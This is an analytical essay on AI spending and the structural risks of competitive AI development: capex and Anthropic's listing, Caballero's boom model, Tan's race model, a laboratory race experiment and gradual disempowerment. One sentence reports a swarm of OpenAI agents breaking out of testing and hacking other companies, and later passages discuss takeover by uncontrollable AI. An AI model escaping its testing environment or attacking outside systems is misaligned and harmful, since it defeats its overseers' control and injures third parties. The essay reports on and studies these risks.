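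Two beliefs could sustain spending on frontier AI. The first is that more computing power yields better models, and results can confirm or refute it. The second is that rivals will keep spending, and it is partly self-fulfilling. A company may hold either belief without the other. For example, it might doubt that its next model will be much better but train it anyway in case a competitor's is.

### Spending, revenue and Anthropic's listing

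Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spent $410 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) puts the technology giants' AI spending for 2026 at about $750 billion, an increase of more than 80 per cent if the two counts cover the same things. All four companies kept to their plans when they reported results in October. Amazon still intended to spend about $220 billion and Alphabet up to $205 billion, although Alphabet's shares lost nearly $500 billion in value the day after its report. Bank of America thinks the total could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' operations bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

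Revenue is growing quickly too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 per cent more than in the second. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. By the end of October its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $81 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, but that figure comes from a single unnamed source.

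The two developers' annualised revenue totals $131 billion, about 17 per cent of the $750 billion. The comparison is crude because data centres last for several years and also serve other customers. Microsoft's cloud business grew by 48 per cent in a year, and Google's more than doubled. But the builders clearly expect far more revenue than anyone is earning from frontier AI today.

Investors put a price on such expectations when Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and a private sale of shares added $26 billion. At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar securities. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.91 on the second.

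Earlier in the year, PitchBook (2026) calculated that to justify a lower valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and would have to keep 40 to 50 per cent of it after the direct costs of serving customers. Starting from $81 billion, revenue would have to grow by roughly 44 to 54 per cent a year for four years. The target isn't absurd, since Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by 14 per cent in October alone, but few companies of any size have kept up such growth for long.

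A share price is an imperfect measure of what people believe about AI, because index funds buy whatever is in the index, regardless of their managers' opinions. These funds could hold as much as 30 per cent of the Anthropic shares on offer by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Anthropic has also committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing power. That is about 11 years of revenue at October's rate, and the $107.3 billion from the listing and the private sale would cover 12 per cent of it. Anthropic can keep these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing, or if investors and lenders continue to expect that it will.

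### What the results can show

A developer can test fairly directly the belief that more computing power makes models better. It trains several small models, measures how their errors fall as computing power rises, and uses the pattern to predict how a much larger model will perform. If the larger model performs worse than predicted, the prediction was wrong, whatever other companies believe.

Customers provide a second test, since a model could score better without being more useful to anybody. Anthropic had 11,900 customers each worth at least $100,000 a year by the end of September 2026, up from just over 1,500 nine months earlier, and customers can stop paying for a product that doesn't work. Less welcome evidence that the capabilities already exist comes from a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), which broke out of testing and hacked other companies.

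Like the supercomputer designers, AI developers base their expectations on real improvements. But computing power may not account for all of the improvement, since developers also find better methods. In 2026 Google researchers published a way to run models with far less memory, and the Chinese company Moonshot released a cheaper model called Kimi K3. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that both set off falls in technology shares, the first because investors feared lower demand for memory chips. AI could therefore keep improving even if the spending on data centres turns out to have been too high.

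Some of the reported demand also comes from within the industry. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has yet paid anything. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft were among the buyers in Anthropic's private share sale. Alphabet owns nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Both companies sell Anthropic computing power, so part of their cloud growth comes from its spending. In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president writes that such arrangements make "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

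Anthropic's sales to ordinary businesses aren't circular in this way, though it's not always clear which customers count as ordinary. Meta, one of its largest, is also building data centres and training its own models.

### What companies believe about their rivals

It is much harder to find out how far companies spend because they expect others to. The best evidence would be an internal plan showing that a company would cut its budget if its rivals cut theirs. Public statements by executives and investors are only suggestive. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta raised its planned spending to as much as $145 billion, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts the company had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop. Meta was plainly spending on an expectation, but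 that expectation could have been about the technology, its competitors or both.

Outsiders tend to point to competition. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, expects most of the value to go to whoever is at the frontier. If company leaders agree, they are closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the coordination game, because a developer would have even more to gain from continuing if its rivals stopped. President Trump has made a similar argument about countries, saying the United States must keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China.

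Companies behind the leaders have a further reason to continue, because a slowdown could keep them behind. When several chief executives called for slower development in September 2026, the fund manager Gary Tan doubted that the rest of the industry would "accept the current pecking order". *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) quotes him among investors who expected little lasting effect. Tirpitz had much the same objection to freezing the German navy in second place.

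A cloud company with more orders than capacity would presumably keep building data centres even if all its rivals stopped, while a developer training a new model mainly to avoid falling behind could then slow down. Beliefs about rivals therefore probably matter more to training new models than to building data centres, though the two are connected because developers rent much of the data centres' capacity.

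### Caballero's model of an AI boom

Investors also have beliefs about one another. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2025) presents a model in which high valuations of AI companies can be justified and still collapse without any bad news about the technology.

He first models production in an economy with conventional capital, such as factories, and AI capital, which does the work of people. Output is *Y* = *A* × *K*<sub>c</sub><sup>α</sup> × *N*<sup>1−α</sup>, where *K*<sub>c</sub> is conventional capital, *N* is human and artificial labour together, and *A* and α are constants. Human labour contributes 1 to *N*, and each unit of AI capital adds a fixed amount, up to a limit that might come from data shortages or firms' limited ability to reorganise.

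Usually, each extra machine earns less than the one before, because the same number of workers has to operate more machines. AI postpones this decline by letting firms add artificial workers along with the machines. The ratio of workers to machines then stays the same, and so does the return on capital, until AI reaches its limit and the return begins to fall again.

Workers in the model spend everything they earn, and capitalists own all the capital. A capitalist with wealth *W* spends κ*W*<sup>φ</sup>, where κ is a constant and φ is between 0 and 1, so richer capitalists spend a smaller share of their wealth. If φ is 0.5, a capitalist four times as rich as another spends only twice as much.

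Capitalists' wealth, *W*, stays constant when the income it earns at interest rate *R* equals their spending, κ*W*<sup>φ</sup>. This means *RW* = κ*W*<sup>φ</sup>, or *R* = κ*W*<sup>φ−1</sup>. If φ is 0.5, quadrupling their wealth halves the interest rate. AI strengthens the effect by moving income from workers, who save nothing, to capitalists, who save a lot. Caballero calls this the funding feedback, because a boom that makes capitalists richer also makes borrowing cheaper.

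Together, these two parts of the model can produce more than one stable outcome, as the hypothetical figures below show. Returns are in per cent a year, after subtracting wear and tear.

| Capital stock | What capital earns | What investors require |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 300 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 7 | 6 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 |

The economy can settle at 100, with little capital and high interest rates, or at 500, with a lot of capital and low interest rates. It could in principle also balance at 300, but it wouldn't stay there. If capital fell slightly, returns would be too low to attract investors, and if it rose slightly, more investors would come in.

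Getting from 100 to 500 is the difficult part. At 200, capital earns 7 per cent and investors want 8.5, so they will hold it only if they expect its price to rise by 1.5 per cent a year. Its price can rise because data centres take time and money to build, so an existing one can be worth more than it cost. Building must be hard enough that new construction doesn't quickly remove this premium, but not so hard that the boom becomes too expensive to sustain.

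The price then determines how much companies build. Economists write *q* for the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. In Caballero's model, the capital stock grows at a rate of ψ ln *q* − δ, where ψ measures how strongly companies respond to prices and δ is wear and tear. Suppose ψ is 0.5 and δ is 10 per cent. The stock then stays constant when *q* is about 1.22. With equally good chips in both cases, the stock grows by about 10 per cent a year if optimism lifts *q* to 1.5, and shrinks by about 5 per cent a year if *q* falls to 1.1.

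A successful boom therefore begins when investors become optimistic. Valuations jump, and companies build more. As they deploy AI, income shifts to capitalists, who save more, and the extra saving lowers interest rates. The economy eventually reaches the larger capital stock, which the low interest rates justify, and valuations return to normal. Caballero sees the high valuations along the way as the means of reaching that capital stock, not as a sign of irrational exuberance.

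If investors lose confidence halfway, the process reverses. *q* falls, companies build less, and the capital stock shrinks towards the low outcome, as the pessimists expected. Like a depositor in Merton's bank, an investor who stays optimistic during a crash can be right and still lose money.

Caballero argues only that AI "plausibly" meets his model's conditions, and he has not estimated how close the economy is to a turning point. Interest rates fall in his model, but in 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising them and, according to Investing News Network, yields on long-term American government bonds reached levels not seen since 2002. This doesn't refute him, because rates in his model fall only slowly at first, and the model leaves out the inflation that pushed actual rates up. But data centre builders still have to borrow at those higher rates.

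Caballero's model also leaves out debt, the risk that now worries central banks most. Its capitalists own their capital outright, whereas the largest cloud companies issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market in 2026, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. In the model, a fall in valuations only slows investment, but with enough debt it can also cause bankruptcies.

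### Claims that AI is inevitable

If confidence helps to pay for data centres, company leaders have a reason to describe the future as settled. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how two of them do this, comparing *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI with *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both essays were published in the autumn of 2024 and discuss artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

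Barkett combines close reading with critical discourse analysis, which studies how a text presents the world, what it leaves out and whose position it serves. He finds that both essayists deny being prophets and then make prophecies, present powerful AI as the next stage of human history, and concede real risks within an optimistic story. He also finds that both make their own companies seem necessary to a good outcome without mentioning that these are businesses.

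Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long, while Amodei's is about 10,000 and contains far more hedging. Barkett thinks it significant that two competitors with reasons to sound different still share this structure. He attributes the similarity at least partly to their companies' position, but accepts that imitation and common market pressures may also have contributed.

Barkett examines only two essays and has no comparison group. An optimistic essay by a university scientist or a solar-panel manufacturer might contain several of the same moves, which would then be more typical of optimistic essays than of AI companies. He also acknowledges that his method can't show whether readers believed any of what the essays said.

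Barkett thinks the simpler explanation, that talk of inevitability keeps valuations up, is incomplete because such essays also help to establish their authors as the people entitled to decide what the technology means. He may be right, but the simpler explanation matters more for the spending. An essay that made investors more optimistic could raise *q* and, with it, the number of data centres, though nobody seems to have shown that these two essays did.

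In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both publicly favoured slower development, and six weeks later the four big spenders confirmed their plans. If the leaders' confident talk had been sustaining the spending, one might have expected at least one of those plans to shrink. This is a weak test, because the companies had presumably committed most of their 2026 budgets by then, and because both men were warning that powerful AI would arrive too soon, not that it wouldn't arrive.

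### What a slowdown would strand

A data centre remains useful when developers stop training new models, because its chips can generally run existing models for customers. Analysts made this point in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). One of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected a pause to cause no "material slowdown" in growth.

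Suppose training uses 40 per cent of the computing power and serving customers uses 60 per cent, and developers cut training by half. This frees 20 per cent of the total, and customer demand has to grow by a third to use it. That would take about nine months if demand grew as fast as Microsoft's cloud revenue, and about five months if it doubled every year, as Google's cloud revenue recently has. The example leaves out data centres that open in the meantime. It also assumes that customers would keep wanting more without better models, which seems reasonable for a few months but much less so for several years.

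The money developers have spent training finished models is also gone, but a finished model keeps earning until customers move to a better one. If one developer paused alone, its models would go out of date as usual, but if all developers paused, their models would stay current for longer. For this reason, Billy Leung, an investment strategist quoted by Burgess and colleagues, thought slower development could help companies make money from what they had already built. A developer's past spending on models is therefore a reason to fear pausing alone, but it makes pausing together more attractive.

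Contracts are more of a problem. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an ECB estimate that in mid-2026 eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, had promised more than $4 trillion in payments that did not appear on their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, including leases that have yet to begin and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Nobody has spent this money yet, so it isn't strictly a sunk cost. But a company that can't get out of a contract has to pay regardless of what it decides about its next model, and using the capacity then costs it little extra.

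Repaying debt depends even more directly on continued growth. Lichtenberg writes that the ECB's worries include loans that outlast the things they paid for. If a company borrows for ten years to buy chips that are useful for five and repays an equal amount each year, it still owes half the money when the chips need replacing. The new chips then have to earn enough to pay for themselves and the rest of the old ones. If revenue stays level, the company might be unable to pay for either, even if every chip was busy throughout.

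Share prices probably reflect expectations of better models as well as more customers. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets made this argument just before markets opened on 14 September, the first trading day after the chief executives' call for slower development. An index of chip companies fell 6 per cent that day, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026), but chip shares recovered within about a week. Investors may have decided that a slowdown would do little harm or that it wouldn't happen, and the recovery is consistent with both explanations.

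Shares fell much further in November, for reasons that had little to do with the pace of research. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, says that the Nasdaq fell 10 per cent in the week of Anthropic's listing. Fakti's *Wall Street Journal* (2026), a second-hand account of that newspaper's analysis, puts the fall at 5.3 per cent. Croucher blames the rising cost of borrowing above all, along with a crisis over the leadership of Nvidia. He notes that spending on AI now depends on lenders' faith in future profits, since most of the large cloud companies spend more cash than they generate.

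Lenders could therefore slow frontier AI without meaning to. Anthropic warns in its filing that if its partners can't borrow cheaply enough, capacity it has ordered "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Fakti describes how a slowdown could reinforce itself, as lower share prices make it harder to raise money, companies postpone data centres, and their suppliers earn and invest less.

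In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, companies built far more network capacity than their customers needed. Demand eventually caught up and the networks came into use, but by then many of the companies that built them were bankrupt. The risk of similar losses could give the owners of AI data centres and their lenders a reason to oppose a long slowdown, even if every chip stayed in use.

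## Structural AI risk in theory, models and an experiment

If data centres turn out to be a bad investment, the people who paid for them will bear most of the loss, but competition in AI could also harm people who have no money in it. Researchers call much of this danger structural AI risk because it arises from the incentives and conditions under which people build and use AI, rather than from one faulty system or malicious user.

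### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed a structural perspective because they thought analysts were sorting the dangers of AI into only two kinds, accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse happens when someone uses a working system harmfully, for example to fake a video. Sorting dangers this way focuses attention on the last step before the harm, and therefore on remedies such as better engineering or tighter control of users.

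Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back in the chain of causes as well. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and some scholars think this helped to start and widen the First World War. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, so any part they played in causing the war was structural. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

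Structural risks differ from accidents and misuse in how much one person or organisation could change the risk by behaving differently. A more careful engineer can prevent an accident, and a malicious user can decide not to do harm. In many situations, though, Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect the risk to stay about the same whichever single actor changes. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

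Making each AI system safer doesn't necessarily help in such situations, and it can make them worse. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side knowing that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and its rival's AI has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays hidden is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). If engineers improve the AI's chance of finding each submarine to 99 per cent, that figure falls to about 10 per cent. The improved system makes fewer mistakes and does what its owner wants, but the country with the submarines now has more reason to fire first in a crisis.

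Competition can also cause accidents. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody in early 2018, investigators found that Uber's engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. A more cautious engineer might have prevented this crash, but would have worked under the same pressure.

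The Uber case also shows why some people dislike the word "structural". In the comments on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah observed that the word suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. At Uber, particular people switched off a brake. Their incentives explain why, and would probably have tempted others to do the same, but they can still be blamed for it.

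### Competition as selection

Dafoe had already published a theory of the origins of such pressure in 2015. He restated it ten years later in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, when he directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He thinks constructivists were right about the details of how inventors and firms make decisions but wrong to dismiss the large patterns. People did not choose all of these patterns. The agricultural revolution, for instance, probably left the typical person less healthy for a very long time.

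Dafoe argues that "it's military economic competition that forces us through" the door a new technology opens. He is replying to opponents of determinism, who like to say that technology merely opens the door and people decide whether to walk through it. Many groups can ignore a new technology as long as nobody uses it against them. Once one group gains an advantage from it, the others either adopt it too or gradually lose their resources to that group. This applies both to countries at war and to firms in a market.

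Unlike a self-fulfilling prophecy, this process doesn't need most people to believe in the trend. Suppose an industry has ten equally large firms, and one adopts a technology that lets it grow by 10 per cent a year. The other nine think the technology is a fad and grow by 5 per cent. Even if they never change their minds, the adopter's share of the industry rises from 10 per cent to half in about 47 years and to 92 per cent after a century. The sceptics can influence only their own firms, which make up a shrinking share of the industry. If the technology let the adopter grow by 50 per cent a year, its share would reach half in just over six years.

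MacKenzie's reluctant managers therefore faced a penalty whatever they believed. If Dafoe is right, persuading most of them to hold back would achieve little as long as a few went ahead and profited.

But the theory only works if the advantage is real. Britain and France built Concorde, and the United States lost very little by not following them. Selection also works only if the winners can take resources from the others, which is why the military funding that sheltered American machine-tool makers delayed the consequences of their choices. It can also take a long time, as the 47 years in the example suggest. And the theory is easier to apply to history than to use for prediction, because anyone looking back can describe whatever survived as advantageous.

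Competition can override a government's doubts about safety, at least by its own account. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons can cause accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed.

### A disaster that both racers share

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) and argues that even a catastrophic risk may not stop them from competing.

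The first player to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − π, the AI causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. On average, the two players can expect:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

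In an invented example, the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), π is 80 per cent, *I* is 40, *D* is 1,000 and the AI is worth 100. The expected loss from the disaster is then 200 for each player. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 40 = −160, and the follower's is −200. Both expect to lose, but leading is better by 40. Doubling *D* to 2,000 lowers the payoffs to −360 and −400, which leaves leading better by the same 40.

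Leading beats following when *V* is above 50 (40 ÷ 0.8), but deploying pays for itself, after allowing for the risk, only when *V* is above 300 (240 ÷ 0.8). Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", because a player in it deploys while expecting to lose by doing so. If *D* rises to 2,000, the upper limit rises to 550 and the lower one stays at 50. Tan's formal statement of this result subtracts the limits in the wrong order, but the region does widen. Players are no keener to deploy than before, but some deployments that used to be worth the risk no longer are.

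The size of the disaster doesn't affect the comparison, but its probability does, because the prize is worth having only if the AI is safe. In the example, a player would rather follow than lead if π were below 40 per cent, because the expected prize would then be less than 40. Tan assumes that π rises with the time τ spent on safety research, so that π = 1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>, where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.4 a year, π reaches 40 per cent after about 15 months and 80 per cent after about four years. Two players who each want to deploy just before the other would bring deployment forward towards 15 months, even though both would be much safer if they took four years.

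Safety research still helps in this model. Raising π from 80 to 90 per cent lowers the upper limit of the suicide region from 300 to about 156, but the lower limit only from 50 to 44. The race, however, leaves too little time for the research.

### What the cancellation needs

In Tan's model, the follower suffers the disaster because the leader has deployed. A third possibility is that nobody deploys. Tan leaves this out because he is modelling a race already under way, in which he assumes the rival is accelerating. Including it changes the analysis considerably.

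| What happens (AI worth 100) | Payoff if *D* is 1,000 | Payoff if *D* is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A player deploys first | −160 | −360 |
| A player waits and the rival deploys | −200 | −400 |
| A player waits and nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

A player who is certain that the rival will deploy should still deploy first. But suppose she is uncertain and can deploy first if she chooses. With *D* at 1,000, she should wait unless she thinks the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to deploy. With *D* at 2,000, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. The larger disaster therefore makes an uncertain player more cautious.

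The middle of the suicide region is a coordination game like the run on Merton's bank, so credible assurance would be enough to stop both players. Above the region, the leader would deploy even if she completely trusted her rival. If the AI's value *V* is 400, she can expect 80 from deploying, compared with 0 if both wait. The follower would still get −200, so together they would lose 120. This remains a prisoner's dilemma until *V* reaches 550, where the leader's gain covers both players' expected losses.

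Other researchers had reached similar conclusions about the period before a race begins. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the expected cost of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: high trust, large gains from cooperating, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, little to gain from not cooperating when others do, and large shared losses. The last of these is compatible with Tan's claim that shared losses don't matter, because Tan's players have already ruled out cooperation.

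The cancellation also requires the disaster to be equally bad and equally likely whoever deploys. Tan considers a player who believes that her own AI would be safer than her rival's. If she puts her chance of success at 80 per cent and her rival's at 70, deploying first appears to reduce the expected loss from the disaster by 100 when *D* is 1,000. That exceeds her deployment cost of 40, so she should want to be first even if the AI is worth nothing to her. A larger *D* makes this motive stronger. Both players can believe that their own AI is safer, but at least one of them must be mistaken.

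The most doubtful assumption is probably that the winner takes nearly all of the prize. If the follower gets 30 per cent, leading beats following only when *V* is above 125, not 50. If the follower gets more than half, each company would rather wait for the other to go first. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, admitted that the advantage of being first in AI might be weak or absent, since later firms can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also doubted that the race has an end. In an endless race, a company that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead, although a company with a close rival can't.

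Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to share the prize, and in the first example the follower would need a little over 45 per cent of it. Countries or companies that expect to win would be unlikely to offer that much, and their promise to pay would have to be believable. The other is to make whoever causes a disaster liable for 2*D*, the total cost to the two players. After an existential disaster there would be no court to collect the money. Tan replies that a company can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so liability for smaller disasters would discourage the recklessness that leads to larger ones. This seems partly right, but liability is limited by the fact that a company can't pay more than it owns.

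He is less optimistic about smaller disasters that serve as warnings, because they don't change the prize for winning. Under his own formula, though, they could help a little more than that suggests. If a warning convinces both players that π is lower than they had thought, the AI has to be worth more before either of them will deploy it. A warning might also convince each player that the other is frightened, but this matters only if somebody can still wait.

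### A race in the laboratory

Models like Tan's assume that players calculate their payoffs correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in pairs and watched what they did.

Each participant chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each additional round. A participant's risk of a setback rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 per cent version, someone who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30 per cent risk.

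Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, and they expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. Instead, participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices.

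The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after seeing those results. The analyses covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The estimated coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64 in the two fullest statistical models mean that the odds were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, which would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, though this result was only marginally significant in the fullest model.

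The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants chose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. With many comparisons, a result this strong can easily arise by chance, so the experiment should be repeated with race position as a registered prediction.

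The rules also gave losing players a good reason to take risks. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher payoff from Unsafe choices without that risk. A player could recognize this without being afraid of falling behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. Some of its players always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, while others start with either Safe or Unsafe and then respond to the opponent's last move. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, the winning strategy is to always choose Unsafe if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, to start Unsafe and then respond if it is 60 per cent, and to start Safe and then respond if it is 90 per cent. But in the version that best fits the participants, there is a lot of random behaviour and payoffs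 have hardly any influence. This version reproduces the general pattern but gives little reason to think that these strategies explain it.

The researchers conclude that policy should try to reduce competitive pressure as well as the risks that individuals take. This may be good advice, but the experiment can't support it directly, because every participant faced a competitor under the same rules. To find out whether competition made people less careful, the researchers would have needed another group that developed the technology alone or shared the prize.

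The experiment doesn't test Tan's cancellation effect either, because its setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, while Tan's disaster hurts everyone. If anything, it raises doubts about his remedy. Liability is meant to make risk private, but the risk in this game was already private, and raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent had no detectable effect. Real companies might respond quite differently, since they have lawyers, months to think and much more to lose than a participant. They might also be more aggressive because, unlike participants, they have investors waiting for a return. The result about opponents' moves seems most likely to carry over, because it fits what supercomputer designers and navies did when they watched their rivals, but a laboratory game can't show how strong the effect is among AI developers.

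### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

People who want their country to win the race to AGI often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view with a simple table before rejecting it.

| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not race** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

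The numbers only rank the outcomes. The 4 represents what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the winner dominate everyone else, and the 0 represents being dominated, perhaps by an authoritarian state.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that 4 is too high a payoff for racing alone. They argue that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including a takeover by AI that its makers can't control and a war started by a country afraid of losing the race. These would harm the winner too. They also question whether being first to AGI would let a country dominate the others. If racing alone is worth less than 3, the payoff when both countries hold back, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back as well.

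They concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, so the dispute is more about the opponent than the logic of the game, as it was in Tan's model. They consider such certainty implausible and add that countries influence one another, so a government that races makes its rival more likely to race. The government could instead offer cooperation or use carefully designed threats to deter a race. Dafoe and Zwetsloot made a similar point about structural risks generally, citing the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a case in which governments recognised a shared danger.

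This is a good reply to anybody who treats racing as the only rational choice. It may be less effective against people who disagree about the danger. A leader who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that her own engineers will prevent it, will still value winning at 4, believe she is in a prisoner's dilemma, and race, even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about the actual payoffs. Her rival's best response depends on what she believes, so her mistake could leave him with no better option than racing too.

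Proponents of racing also have a safety argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that research on controlling AI may depend on having more capable AI to study, or to do the research, in which case a slowdown would delay the protection along with the danger. Tan's formula, in which waiting always makes AI safer, leaves this possibility out. The argument favours continuing some frontier research, but it doesn't by itself favour matching a rival's pace, since researchers also need time to study each system before the next one replaces it.

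### Gradual disempowerment

The models above all end in a moment of deployment, but competition could also reduce human control without one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that as AI becomes better than human experts in many fields, firms will replace workers and then the managers who make economic decisions, AI-generated material will increasingly shape culture, and governments run by AI will become effective without needing citizens to take part. Each step can make sense to the organisation that takes it, and every AI system can do what its user wants. But institutions have served people partly because they depended on people, and as that dependence disappears, people lose the means to correct them. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the process could become practically irreversible.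 If the argument is right, a company or ministry that kept humans in charge would be at a disadvantage, which is Dafoe's selection argument applied to human influence.

Jedlička thinks accounts like this one are still technologically deterministic, even though they discuss the economy, culture and politics. Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and MacKenzie would presumably have objected to "natural" here too. Jedlička's main complaint is that the feedback they describe runs in only one direction, with each loss of human influence leading to the next and nobody organising against it. He finds it implausible that whole societies would slide towards catastrophe without noticing or fighting about it.

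He lists several processes that could interrupt such a trend. People might form movements for or against AI, and different political systems might adopt it at different speeds. Some people would become attached to AI systems, while others would react against pressure to use them. He also expects beliefs about AI to have effects of their own, as beliefs about the bank did in Merton's example. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI, possibly before anyone has built it.

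His criticism applies even more strongly to Tan's model, which he doesn't discuss. Tan's two players have no voters or employees, and no regulator affects their decisions unless Tan adds one as a remedy. Institutions can change the payoffs long before deployment, as deposit insurance did for bank customers. They can also make competition worse. Jedlička himself describes how American government money and technology companies built an industry that the government now regards as essential to military dominance, and how something similar happened in China.

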